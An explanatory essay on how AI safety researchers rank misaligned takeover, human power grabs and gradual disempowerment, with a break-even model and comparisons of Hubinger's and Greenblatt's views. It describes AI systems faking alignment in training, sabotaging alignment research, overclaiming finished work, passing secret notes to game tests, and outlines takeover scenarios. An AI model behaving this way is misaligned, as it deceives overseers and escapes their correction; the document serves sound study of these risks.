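# Why AI safety researchers who agree on alignment difficulty rank AI risks differently

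## How can people agree on alignment difficulty and still rank AI risks differently?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Much of it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People in the field disagree about what would go wrong if someone built it. Some fear most that the AI itself would take control. Others fear that it would obey a dictator or a small group of plotters. Still others expect people to lose their influence slowly, without any person or AI seizing power.

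Researchers' views on how hard it is to make an AI do what its makers want partly explain which dangers they put first. Pessimists tend to worry more about the AIs themselves, while optimists worry more about the people who own them. But some researchers give similar answers about the difficulty and still rank the dangers differently. Simple arithmetic shows how they can do so without either side making a mistake.

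### Alignment and the main dangers

Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue the aims and respect the limits its developers intend, whatever those are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use a similar narrow sense, in which an aligned system tries to do what its designers or users want, and treat the choice of aims as a separate, ethical question. An AI that faithfully carries out a tyrant's orders therefore counts as aligned if its developers meant it to do so.

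Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, makes the same distinction in the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). At present, people usually rate an AI's outputs, and training reinforces the behaviour they rate well. He explains that this may fail when people can't judge the outputs, for example when they can't tell whether a million lines of code contain a hidden backdoor. Aschenbrenner thinks the problem is solvable, but he worries about an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, driven by AI doing AI research. Developers might then have less than a year to find and fix failures. The difficulty of alignment therefore depends on the kind of system, the time available and the effort spent, so two people who both call alignment "hard" may have different systems or deadlines in mind.

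In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with unintended aims take control from humans. The usual argument for expecting one relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. A misaligned system able to overpower humanity therefore has a reason to do so, almost regardless of its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend this argument, though they call it credible but not yet established. They grant that a misaligned system might be less dangerous if its goals were narrow in time and scope, or if it acted from habit instead of planning.

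A human power grab needs AI that obeys. A person or small group uses it to seize control of a country or the world. An AI-enabled coup is a power grab inside a state, made possible by AI that replaces the people a coup would otherwise need. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation, describes three ways around that dependence:

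- Leaders could replace their staff with AI that is loyal to them alone.
- Developers could build AI with secret loyalties, which each generation of systems passes on to the next.
- A few people could keep to themselves AI that far surpasses human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

People who worry about a foreign autocracy fear that it will get the most powerful AI first and use it to dominate everyone else. Forethought thinks very rapid AI progress might give one country that kind of dominance. If it did, a successful coup in the leading country, currently the United States, could leave the plotters in control of much more than that country.

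People can misuse AI to cause mass harm without seizing power. The standard example is a small group that uses AI to make a biological weapon. According to the think tank IISD, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts biological and chemical risks under malicious use. Its other two categories are malfunctions, which include loss of control, and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy.

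In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as the economy, culture and the state stop depending on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give an example in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025): a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs. They say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to stop this process. Even if every firm had a perfectly obedient AI, some could still lose out to rivals that let the AI make more of the decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts them with the older picture of AI systems that rapidly seize control.

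### What people fear and what they work on

A risk ranking is the order in which a person places AI dangers by probability and severity. A work priority is what the person chooses to work on, which also depends on other factors. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates the good that one extra worker does by multiplying three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Solvability, also called tractability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem. The person's fit for the work matters too. A problem can rate high on some factors and low on others. Ageing, for example, accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health and few institutes study its causes, but many scientists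 think it is very hard to do anything about.

A person can reasonably work on a risk they rank second if far fewer people are working on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone considers misaligned takeover five times as serious a risk as a human power grab. Suppose also that 1,000 people work on takeover and 50 on power grabs, and that doubling the effort would solve the same fraction of either problem. A newcomer would add 0.1% to the effort on takeover or 2% to the effort on power grabs. The second contribution is proportionally twenty times larger, but the problem is a fifth as serious, so the newcomer would do about four times as much good working on power grabs.

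Real cases also show that people don't always work on, or recommend working on, the risks they fear most. Aschenbrenner wrote that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk" just before describing the year he had spent on alignment research. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* puts the concentration of power through AI in the organisation's highest-priority group of problems, and 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on it. Even so, it advises most readers to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire. Its top-rated problem is power-seeking AI takeover, but according to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, the list orders issues by where additional people can do the most good, so it is direct evidence of work priorities and only indirect evidence of what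 its compilers fear most.

A crux is a belief that, if a person changed it, would change how they rank AI risks. Most beliefs that two researchers disagree about are probably not cruxes. For example, one may expect superintelligence in five years and the other in fifteen, but neither would change their ranking if they adopted the other's estimate.

### A break-even model

Three numbers are enough for a first comparison between misaligned takeover and a human power grab.

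- *m* is the probability of a misaligned takeover. Alignment difficulty feeds into it, but so do the effort developers make and the chance that a misaligned system would actually seek power.
- *g* is the probability of a human power grab, given that AI obeys someone.
- *s* is the badness of a power grab relative to a misaligned takeover. At *s* = 1 the two are equally bad. People dispute its size: Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards a value above 1, in what he calls a rough research note.

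The model gives a power grab a chance only where no misaligned takeover happens, which has probability 1 − *m*. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung supply the reasoning behind this step: people who cannot control an AI cannot use it to carry out a plan of their own. With the badness of a misaligned takeover set at 1, its expected harm is simply *m*. The expected harm of a power grab is (1 − *m*) × *g* × *s*. The power grab ranks first when

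(1 − *m*) × *g* × *s* > *m*

and solving for *m* gives the break-even point:

*m* = *gs* / (1 + *gs*)

Anyone whose *m* lies below that value should rank the power grab first, and anyone above it should rank misalignment first.

In an invented example, two researchers, Ines and Karl, both put *m* at 0.20 and *s* at 1. Ines thinks that courts, armies and rival companies would stop nearly every attempt at a power grab, so her *g* is 0.05. Karl expects one AI project to pull far ahead of the rest and does not trust whoever ends up running it, so his *g* is 0.30. Ines's figure for the power grab is 0.80 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.04, which is below the 0.20 for misalignment, so she ranks misalignment first. Karl's figure is 0.80 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.24, so he ranks the power grab first.

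They assign the same probability to a misaligned takeover but disagree about *g*, and their estimates of *g* depend mostly on beliefs about politics and industry. Forethought considers coups significantly more likely if a single project leads the field. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that automated AI research might produce only a small intelligence explosion or none, in which case no developer could hold a large lead. It also acknowledges that ordinary regulation might be enough to keep power spread out. A person can hold any of these views alongside any view of alignment.

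The relative badness *s* can be a crux as well. These are the break-even values of *m* for Ines and Karl at three invented values of *s*:

| | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (*g* = 0.05) | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Karl (*g* = 0.30) | 2.9% | 23% | 60% |

With *m* at 20%, Ines would rank the two risks equally if she came to think a power grab was five times as bad as a misaligned takeover. Karl would switch to ranking misalignment first if he came to think a power grab was a tenth as bad as a misaligned takeover.

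People who are very pessimistic about alignment have much less room to disagree about the ranking. If Karl raised *m* to 0.95 and kept his other numbers, the power grab would come to 0.05 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.015, against 0.95 for misalignment. Even if someone were certain to attempt and win a power grab whenever AI obeyed, it would only come to 0.05. To keep his old ranking, Karl would have to think a power grab more than 63 times as bad as a misaligned takeover. At *s* = 1, any *m* above one half puts misalignment first, since *g* cannot exceed 1. Strong optimism nearly guarantees the opposite ranking, since at *m* = 0.02 a *g* of slightly over 2% is enough to put the power grab first. Between these extremes, a person's view of alignment doesn't determine the ranking.

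In this model, alignment difficulty does not affect how the risk of a coup at home compares with the risk of domination by a foreign autocracy. Each risk has its own *g* and *s*, but both require AI that obeys someone, so both include the factor 1 − *m*, which cancels when they are compared. Even complete agreement about alignment would not help two people decide which of these to fear more.

### What the model leaves out

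The model assumes that any AI that does not take over will obey someone. But an AI could be misaligned and harmless, or too unreliable for anyone to plan a coup around. The more likely these cases are, the more the formula overstates the risk of a power grab.

It also treats the two dangers as mutually exclusive, although they can overlap. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that alignment comes in degrees, so an AI might obey well enough to carry out one catastrophic order and still be liable to take over later. Forethought describes a case that involves both dangers, in which plotters stage a coup with AI that only appears loyal, rule for a while, and then lose power to the AI. One researcher may count this as a human power grab and another as a misaligned takeover, and part of any difference between their rankings would then come from how they classify such cases.

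The dangers can also cause or prevent one another, so a person who takes these links seriously can't change one estimate without changing others. 80,000 Hours notes that would-be dictators may hesitate to use AI that they suspect could turn on them, which would lower *g* as people's estimates of *m* rise. A developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, which lowers *m*, but the contest to become that developer could push people into risky bets, which would raise *m*. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentrated power would, on balance, reduce or worsen the other AI risks.

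The formula leaves out slow failures. Gradual disempowerment needs neither a disobedient AI nor a plotter, so a person could rank it above both of the other dangers without changing their estimates of *m*, *g* or *s*. Some people could also come to dominate others slowly. Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks extreme concentration of power could arrive without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. Anyone who considers only military coups when estimating *g* will miss this possibility.

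Misuse for mass harm also falls outside the model, because it may not require superintelligence and could come earlier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies in which access to a language model made no significant difference to the viability of people's plans for a biological attack, along with newer evidence from AI companies that models are becoming more useful for such work. They think alignment could either increase or reduce this risk. Training an AI to be helpful makes it more useful to an attacker, while training it to refuse dangerous requests protects people only as long as users cannot get around the refusals. According to 80,000 Hours, restricting the best AI to a single actor would reduce the danger, so someone who fears bioweapons most might welcome the concentration of power that worries Karl.

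## When do two researchers really share a view of alignment difficulty?

Ines and Karl were easy to compare because each gave a probability for the same event. Real researchers write essays and give interviews, but only sometimes state odds. They also mean several different things by "alignment is hard" and "alignment is solvable".

Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Evan Hubinger both think today's models are well aligned, though their positions sound opposed. Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests alignment methods at Anthropic, explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) why he is still very worried about future systems. When Garriga-Alonso objected in the essay's comments, Hubinger agreed that the current level of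 investment in alignment was working for now.

They disagree about later models. Garriga-Alonso expects each aligned model to help people align the next one, which will be only slightly smarter. Hubinger thinks this has a reasonable chance of working, but he expects the gap between successive models to grow. He also worries that a misaligned model doing safety research could sabotage it and align its successor to itself.

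### Five questions behind one phrase

Statements about difficulty can differ in at least five ways, so anyone comparing two people has to ask:

- Which system do they have in mind: today's models, an AI that can do a human researcher's job, or superintelligence?
- How much effort do they assume people will make?
- Do they mean that a solution exists, or that people will find and use it in time?
- Is their estimate for an AI turning out misaligned, or for a catastrophe that follows?
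- What else does the estimate take for granted?

The choice of system probably causes the most confusion. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. Hubinger shares Aschenbrenner's worry that people can correct a model only while they can judge what it did.

An AI that can do a human researcher's job lies between today's models and superintelligence. One common plan is to align that AI and then have it work out how to align its more powerful successors. A person could think nobody has any idea how to align a superintelligence and still be optimistic, because they expect to hand the problem to that AI.

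Even people discussing the same model may judge it by different tests. Hubinger considers what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would want if it knew more and could think for longer. He finds it a close call whether he would trust that more than what a median human would want. One commenter replied that the model had covered at most a millionth of the distance, because its good behaviour shows little about what it would prefer if it had far more options.

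Someone can be optimistic about the technical problem of alignment and still expect a bad result, because companies may not put in enough effort or have enough time. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that people could build safe, aligned AI but that companies won't do so without regulation. Transformer reports his view that companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Hubinger warns that if companies leave the hardest problems until the end for AIs to research, a race may not give those AIs enough time to solve them.

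An AI can also be misaligned without causing a catastrophe. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that exaggerate their work and cheat on difficult tasks. Greenblatt doesn't think they have coherent goals of their own or sabotage anything on purpose. Someone who agreed with him could put the probability that today's models are misaligned near 100% and the probability that they will take over near zero. Only the probability of takeover corresponds to *m* in the break-even model.

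Finally, many estimates are conditional. For example, when David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, his new figure was for a scenario with no further progress on alignment. Readers who overlook such a condition may mistake the estimate for a forecast of what will happen.

### What the published scales leave out

Published scales of difficulty reduce all these answers to one position on a line. The best known is a graph by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which Hubinger uses in his essay. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science), to impossible. Hubinger thinks alignment would be at the easy end if developers only had to train away bad behaviour they could easily detect. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible,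 and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

People can use the graph to spread their probability over several levels of difficulty, which suits such an uncertain question. But "as hard as Apollo" leaves open which AI system is that hard to align and whether anyone will make an Apollo-sized effort. The United States paid for the moon landings because its government badly wanted to get there. If AI companies faced a problem of that size with a much smaller budget, they could fail even though the problem was quite solvable.

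Even in the easier comparison, to steam engines, boilers kept exploding for generations while engineers learned from the accidents. Garriga-Alonso expects alignment to work like that, with many failures that people survive and learn from. Hubinger fears that people may get only one chance, since a misaligned model that helps design its successor could pass on its aims before anyone notices.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) expanded Anthropic's range into a more detailed scale. Martin sees alignment research as a way to deal with progressively harder scenarios, so that each advance raises the chance of a good outcome. A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI alignment*, describes how the problems progress from simple reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what its trainers wanted, to deception and gradient hacking, in which an AI manipulates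 its own training. The article also covers what people should expect to observe at different levels, so that evidence can change their minds.

That makes Martin's scale more useful than a comparison with rockets. Two people who disagree can at least ask which failures each expects. But an AI probably has to be very capable before it can manipulate its own training, so a person who chooses a high position on the scale may think alignment is difficult, or may just have a more powerful system in mind. A position on the scale also doesn't give the chance that people will solve the problem in time.

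In March 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, tried to convert Olah's labels into person-years of work. Most of the estimates came from chatbots that the contributor had asked to research the question, so they are very rough:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million |
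| P versus NP so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

The contributor guessed that alignment was 10–20% done and probably not on course to be finished before superintelligence arrives. That guess, combined with the last row of the table, implies a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The low end is within the range for steam engine safety, and even the high end is less than a tenth of the total for Apollo.

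The method's weak point is its estimate of the fraction of the work already done. Someone who thinks most of today's methods will fail on superintelligence might put it at 1%, which would raise the high end to 2.7 million person-years, not far short of Apollo. So the method works only if people already agree on how far the field has come, which is much of what they disagree about. Person-years are also a poor measure of problems that need a new idea. P versus NP has taken fewer person-years than steam engine safety and is still unsolved. Person-years don't convert directly into calendar years either, because adding researchers doesn't always speed up a project.

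### Why two people with the same total may not agree

Many people in the field summarise their views in one number, their "probability of doom" or P(doom). *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* shows why this number is a bad basis for comparison. When Buck Shlegeris asked his colleague Ryan Greenblatt for his P(doom), Greenblatt said it depended on the definition. He gave about 35% for misaligned takeover and perhaps 50% for something going catastrophically wrong. The second figure includes the first, along with authoritarian takeovers and power grabs by people who do very bad things.

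Suppose a hypothetical second person also says 50%, but gets there by adding 10% for misaligned takeover and 40% for power grabs. Greenblatt considers misaligned takeover more than twice as likely as all the other catastrophes together, while the second person considers it a quarter as likely as a power grab. They disagree about misalignment and would probably rank the risks in opposite orders. A hypothetical third person with 35% for takeover and 5% for everything else would agree exactly with Greenblatt about takeover but report a lower total, 40%.

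Totals also depend on what people count as doom. Greenblatt leaves out takeovers by AI systems that turn out to be fairly reasonable, as well as cases in which a few people gain great power but use it acceptably or later lose it. Someone who counted every permanent loss of human control would report a higher figure even if they expected the same future.

P(doom) also doesn't measure how good the outcomes without doom would be. Greenblatt guesses that even a broadly democratic world that avoided misalignment would achieve only 10–20% of its potential value. Someone else with the same P(doom) might expect such a world to achieve nearly all of it.

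### How to compare two people

A fairer comparison starts with each person's own statements and their dates. The dates matter because people change their minds and because "current models" refers to different models every few months. The next step is to sort the statements by the five questions and mark any question that either person hasn't answered. An unanswered question doesn't count as agreement, even if the answer is easy to guess.

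The comparison then ends in one of three verdicts:

- The match is full if both people have answered all five questions at around the same time and their answers are close.
- It is partial if their answers are close on some questions, but differ or are missing on others.
- It is only verbal if they use the same words, but their statements answer different questions or conflict once sorted.

Two researchers with the same beliefs about power grabs will rank the dangers in the same order if their probabilities of misaligned takeover fall on the same side of the break-even point. Karl's break-even point was 23%, so he and a friend who shared his beliefs about power grabs would agree on the ranking if they put misaligned takeover at 5% and 20%. They would disagree if they put it at 20% and 25%, even though those estimates are much closer.

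Partial agreement can be enough for some purposes. If two researchers agree on how hard it would be to align superintelligence, and both think only superintelligence could take over, then disagreeing about how hard it is to align today's chatbots shouldn't affect their risk rankings much. It might still affect how much they trust the companies that make them.

### Hubinger and Greenblatt

Hubinger and Greenblatt are a good test of this method because both do technical work on AI safety, expect trouble with superhuman systems, and have given probabilities.

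Hubinger divides the alignment problem into "outer alignment", which is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and "inner alignment", which is making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well when nobody can check. He thinks researchers have so far encountered only the easy version of the inner problem and haven't really encountered the outer one. At the beginning of 2024, he estimated how likely each of three routes to inner misalignment was to prove catastrophic.

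He estimated a 5–10% chance that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce a misaligned AI. By 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5% because much larger models trained this way had remained predictors rather than becoming agents with goals.

Hubinger gave 10–15% to the possibility that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, would bring out a misaligned persona. A persona is one of the many characters a model can play after learning from human text. The misaligned personas researchers have found often write out their schemes in their visible reasoning. Hubinger thinks they resemble AI villains from fiction. He expects that as models improve, training will favour personas based on the model's own guess at how a real superintelligence would act, and these could hide their misalignment much better.

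The largest share, 20–25%, went to reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a business. The argument has several steps:

1. Such tasks reward an AI for gathering resources and influence.
2. Enough of this training is likely to produce an agent with long-term goals.
3. Most such agents would want to keep their goals, so they would pretend to be aligned during training.
4. Training that judges only results would then no longer correct those goals.

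In 2025, Hubinger still considered this the most worrying route, though he thought companies had done little of the training it would require. Garriga-Alonso rejects the third step. He thinks models reason much as humans do, and that a model that has learned to accept correction will keep accepting it.

Hubinger's odds and Greenblatt's 35% are estimates of different things, though they look similar once Hubinger's are combined. If his three routes were independent, and pre-training had its newer figure, the chance that at least one would prove catastrophic would be 29–39%. But the routes leave out outer alignment, and he hasn't updated two of the figures since 2024. His odds are for a catastrophe, which need not be a takeover, and he doesn't say how much effort he assumes people will make to prevent one. In the comments he adds only that he puts each scenario below 50%. Greenblatt's 35% is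 unconditional and covers every kind of misaligned takeover. It was also at least five months old when the podcast came out, because editing took that long.

Greenblatt has also given a much lower figure. Transformer reports that he thinks the world could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7% with political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work. He considers the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

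The 7% and the 35% are compatible because the first applies to a world where people make a great effort, while the second averages over everything he thinks might happen. If he held both views at once and gave that effort a 10% chance, his estimate for the other worlds would have to be about 38%, since 0.10 × 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.38 ≈ 0.35. If he gave it a 50% chance, that estimate would have to be 63%. Readers would take him for an optimist about alignment if they knew only the 7%, but might well take him for a pessimist if they knew only the 35%.

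The clearest disagreement is about today's models. Hubinger calls most of them "pretty well aligned", while Greenblatt says the opposite in almost the same words. In his experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, models often stop early on large tasks and claim to have finished. When he asks another AI to review the work, the reviewer sometimes believes the first model's misleading account, occasionally even when he has told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He would call a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest.

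Some of this gap comes from the different tasks they give models. Greenblatt acknowledges that his are unusually hard and difficult to check, which makes the problems more common and more visible. He also thinks there is about a 70% chance that the exact behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year. But the difference in tasks doesn't seem to explain the whole disagreement. Hubinger believes people can still understand what models are doing by reviewing it directly, whereas Greenblatt often discovers later that the work went much worse than he had thought.

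Greenblatt and Hubinger are much closer on superhuman AI, and for similar reasons. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt says that extremely capable AI systems will be harder to align than current ones. At present, developers test a model, find bad behaviour, trace it to the training and correct it. Greenblatt expects this process to stop working once people no longer understand what the AI is doing. Hubinger's account of outer alignment describes almost the same failure.

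Both also expect to rely on AI for alignment research and worry about how that could go wrong. Hubinger stresses deliberate sabotage, while Greenblatt's post stresses careless work that looks good. These are the results of sorting their statements:

| Question | Hubinger | Greenblatt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | Pretty well aligned | Pretty misaligned, especially on hard tasks | Differ |
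| AI that does alignment research | A good plan, but the AI might sabotage the work | Probably unavoidable, but the AI might hide poor work | Mostly agree |
| Superhuman AI | People may be unable to judge what it does | The cycle of testing and correction breaks down | Agree |
| Effect of great effort | Proposes research, gives no estimate | Misalignment risk could fall to 7% | Gap |
| Enough time? | A race may leave too little | Expects four or five years of AI progress in one | Similar worry |
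| Outcome | Odds that each route proves catastrophic | Odds of misaligned takeover | Different questions |
| Conditions | Mostly unstated | 35% without conditions, 7% with them | Gap |

Both researchers expect superhuman AI to be hard to align, and they largely agree on why, but their published figures don't show that they share a value of *m*.

Their views may also have moved closer since Hubinger wrote his essay, which said that the misaligned personas found so far were easy to detect. In the August interview, Dwarkesh Patel described a newer case, in which AI systems inside OpenAI hacked a software package manager and used it to pass each other secret notes about how to do well in tests for about a month before anyone caught them. Hubinger might well say something different after that case, but comparing the researchers' earlier statements can't show whether he would.

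Even a full match would not show how Hubinger ranks the risks, because his essay discusses only misalignment. Greenblatt's numbers allow a rough calculation. Subtracting his 35% from his 50% leaves 15 percentage points for other catastrophes. If these were all power grabs, *g* would be 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23, and the break-even point at *s* = 1 would be about 19%. His 35% is above that point, so misalignment ranks first. His 7% is below it, and with the same *g*, the figure for a power grab would be 0.93 × 0.23 ≈ 0.21, three times the figure for misalignment.

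That second ranking is not necessarily his, though. A world that coordinated on AI safety might also be better at preventing power grabs, so *g* might fall along with *m*. Knowing how he would rank the dangers in that world would require his estimate of power grabs under the same conditions as his 7%.

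## Will humans lose control suddenly or gradually?

Hubinger and Greenblatt worry mostly about AI systems that deceive or cheat the people who build them. Other researchers are at least as alarmed about losing control but expect it to happen differently. Some think an AI could take over in days, while others think people will hand over one decision after another for years, until they can no longer take back control. These scenarios can lead to different risk rankings because some require alignment to fail and others don't.

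### A takeover without warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tell the best-known sudden story, most fully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, it goes like this:

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They reward behaviour in training, and the AI ends up with goals that only loosely resemble what they wanted.
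2. Almost any such goals give a superintelligence a reason to gather resources and to stop people from interfering.
3. The AI understands this, so it behaves well for as long as people could still shut it down.
4. Once it can win, it acts, using technology that people don't have and may not understand.
5. Everyone dies because the AI uses up what people need to live. It doesn't have to hate them.

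In 2022 Yudkowsky illustrated the fourth step with an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories, persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, and uses them to build microscopic machines that kill everyone at the same moment. He meant this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so showing that the method wouldn't work would not refute his argument. This also makes the story hard to test.

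Speed matters because people may get only one chance, a fear Hubinger shares. Tests on an AI that is too weak to take over may not show how a stronger one will behave. Yudkowsky doesn't expect early warnings to help much. He thinks that if an AI plotted openly before it learned to hide its plans, its operators would find a reason to carry on, perhaps after training away the visible signs. He and Soares have little reason to ask who would own the AI, since they expect it to obey nobody.

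### Christiano's two kinds of failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called the surprise takeover a stereotype and wrote that failure would probably come in one of two other ways.

The first starts with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can check quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources. As AI takes over more work, the gap between what is measured and what people want grows. An automated police force might make people feel safe by hiding its own failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people would fix such problems by choosing better measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for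 them to follow. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

In the second scenario, some AI systems want influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that wants influence has reason to perform well, so developers can't easily distinguish it from one that shares their goals. Such systems make themselves useful for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, and the failures spread. Once people can't recover from the failures, the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. *What failure looks like* also includes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

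In Christiano's second ending, people lose control abruptly after years of gradual change. Kulveit and colleagues cite him as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, but a reader objected that he had described a sudden case himself. Christiano doubted that AI would become powerful quickly enough to surprise its makers, but people could still lose control suddenly even if AI improves slowly.

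In 2021, on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse course. He compared AI systems to employees and imagined people delegating work to 100 billion of them. By then, he said, the AI systems would be much more powerful than humans, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want to go back.

Christiano introduces both failures as the most important problems if developers don't solve alignment, which means making AI systems that try to do what people intend.

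### Critch and the firms nobody can stop

Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI causes it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) contains the best known. Companies hand their management to AI because it makes decisions faster than people do, and their competitors have to follow. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and together they make their own materials, machines and electricity, until they need nothing from anyone else. People eventually realise that the companies' goals won't keep them alive, but by then they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Production uses up or ruins the farmland, water and air that people need and machines don't.

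A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues in much the same way no matter who performs each part. Critch gives wars and economies as obvious examples. In the story about companies, the process is competitive pressure to produce. If one ruthless company became kind, a less scrupulous competitor could take its customers, so changing the goals of a single company or its AI would achieve little.

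In the discussion of Critch's post, Christiano objected that a company whose AI is aligned with its shareholders can also automate everything, join the same trade network and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If every company kept serving its shareholders' interests, people would still own the whole network and could direct the companies to protect the farmland.

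### How an economy, a culture and a state could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues extend Critch's worry about competition to all of society. They think today's institutions serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

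In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending, and pay for human labour makes up around 60% of national income. Most people have money to spend because they do useful work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI might do nearly all mental work better than people, which would leave workers with no other work to move to.

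Other pressures besides competition would speed this up. An employer can copy a trained AI but has to train each new worker. Employers also pay taxes on human workers and follow safety rules that don't apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

If humans lose control gradually, the result might be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy. A worse outcome is absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

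As AI comes to produce most of what people read and watch, and even to keep them company, culture could change in a similar way. Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is otherwise critical of the paper, thinks it makes a great point about this. In the past, a group whose beliefs killed its members or stopped them from working would lose out to other groups. If AI did the work, a group could prosper even if its beliefs were terrible for its human members.

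States would no longer need their citizens as workers, soldiers or officials if AI could do these jobs. Institutions can now correct one another, for instance when governments regulate companies. But companies that gain from replacing people can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people.

### A state that lives on AI

A hypothetical example shows how this might work. A country's economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60, and its government taxes all income at 30%. AI later triples output to 300 units, but total wages fall to 6.

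| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 6 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Revenue from wages | 18 | 1.8 |

Before AI, a general strike threatens nearly all the government's revenue, because factories and offices can't run without workers. Afterwards, the government has three times as much money, but a strike by every remaining worker costs it only about 2% of its revenue, so it has almost no financial reason to listen to its citizens.

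A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labor might still treat them generously. It could afford to pay everyone a comfortable income, and voters could demand one while elections still work. But if a later government halved the payments, citizens couldn't put pressure on it by refusing to work, and automated police would follow orders to break up protests.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), but he doesn't think the link between taxes and representation is crucial. He thinks ordinary people's influence depends more on their ability to strike or rebel if a government pushes them too far, and on the government's need to keep them alive to do the work. He accepts that dictators have often ignored what their people wanted, but he says even dictators had to keep enough people alive to produce and fight.

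The example so far explains how most citizens could lose their influence, but not how the ministers and the owners of the AI would lose theirs, which has to happen before humanity as a whole is disempowered. The paper attributes that loss to competition. Ministers let AI draft, interpret and enforce the law because it does so faster and better, and they can't take the work back without falling behind other countries.

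This is the weakest step in the argument. Davidson points out that a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. If developers had solved alignment, those people could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where events were heading. They would have strong selfish reasons not to lose control, and they would be few enough to make a deal. They could also tax income earned by AI at more than 50%. Even if they couldn't agree, they could wait in a bunker while their AIs competed, then take charge of whatever the AIs had won.

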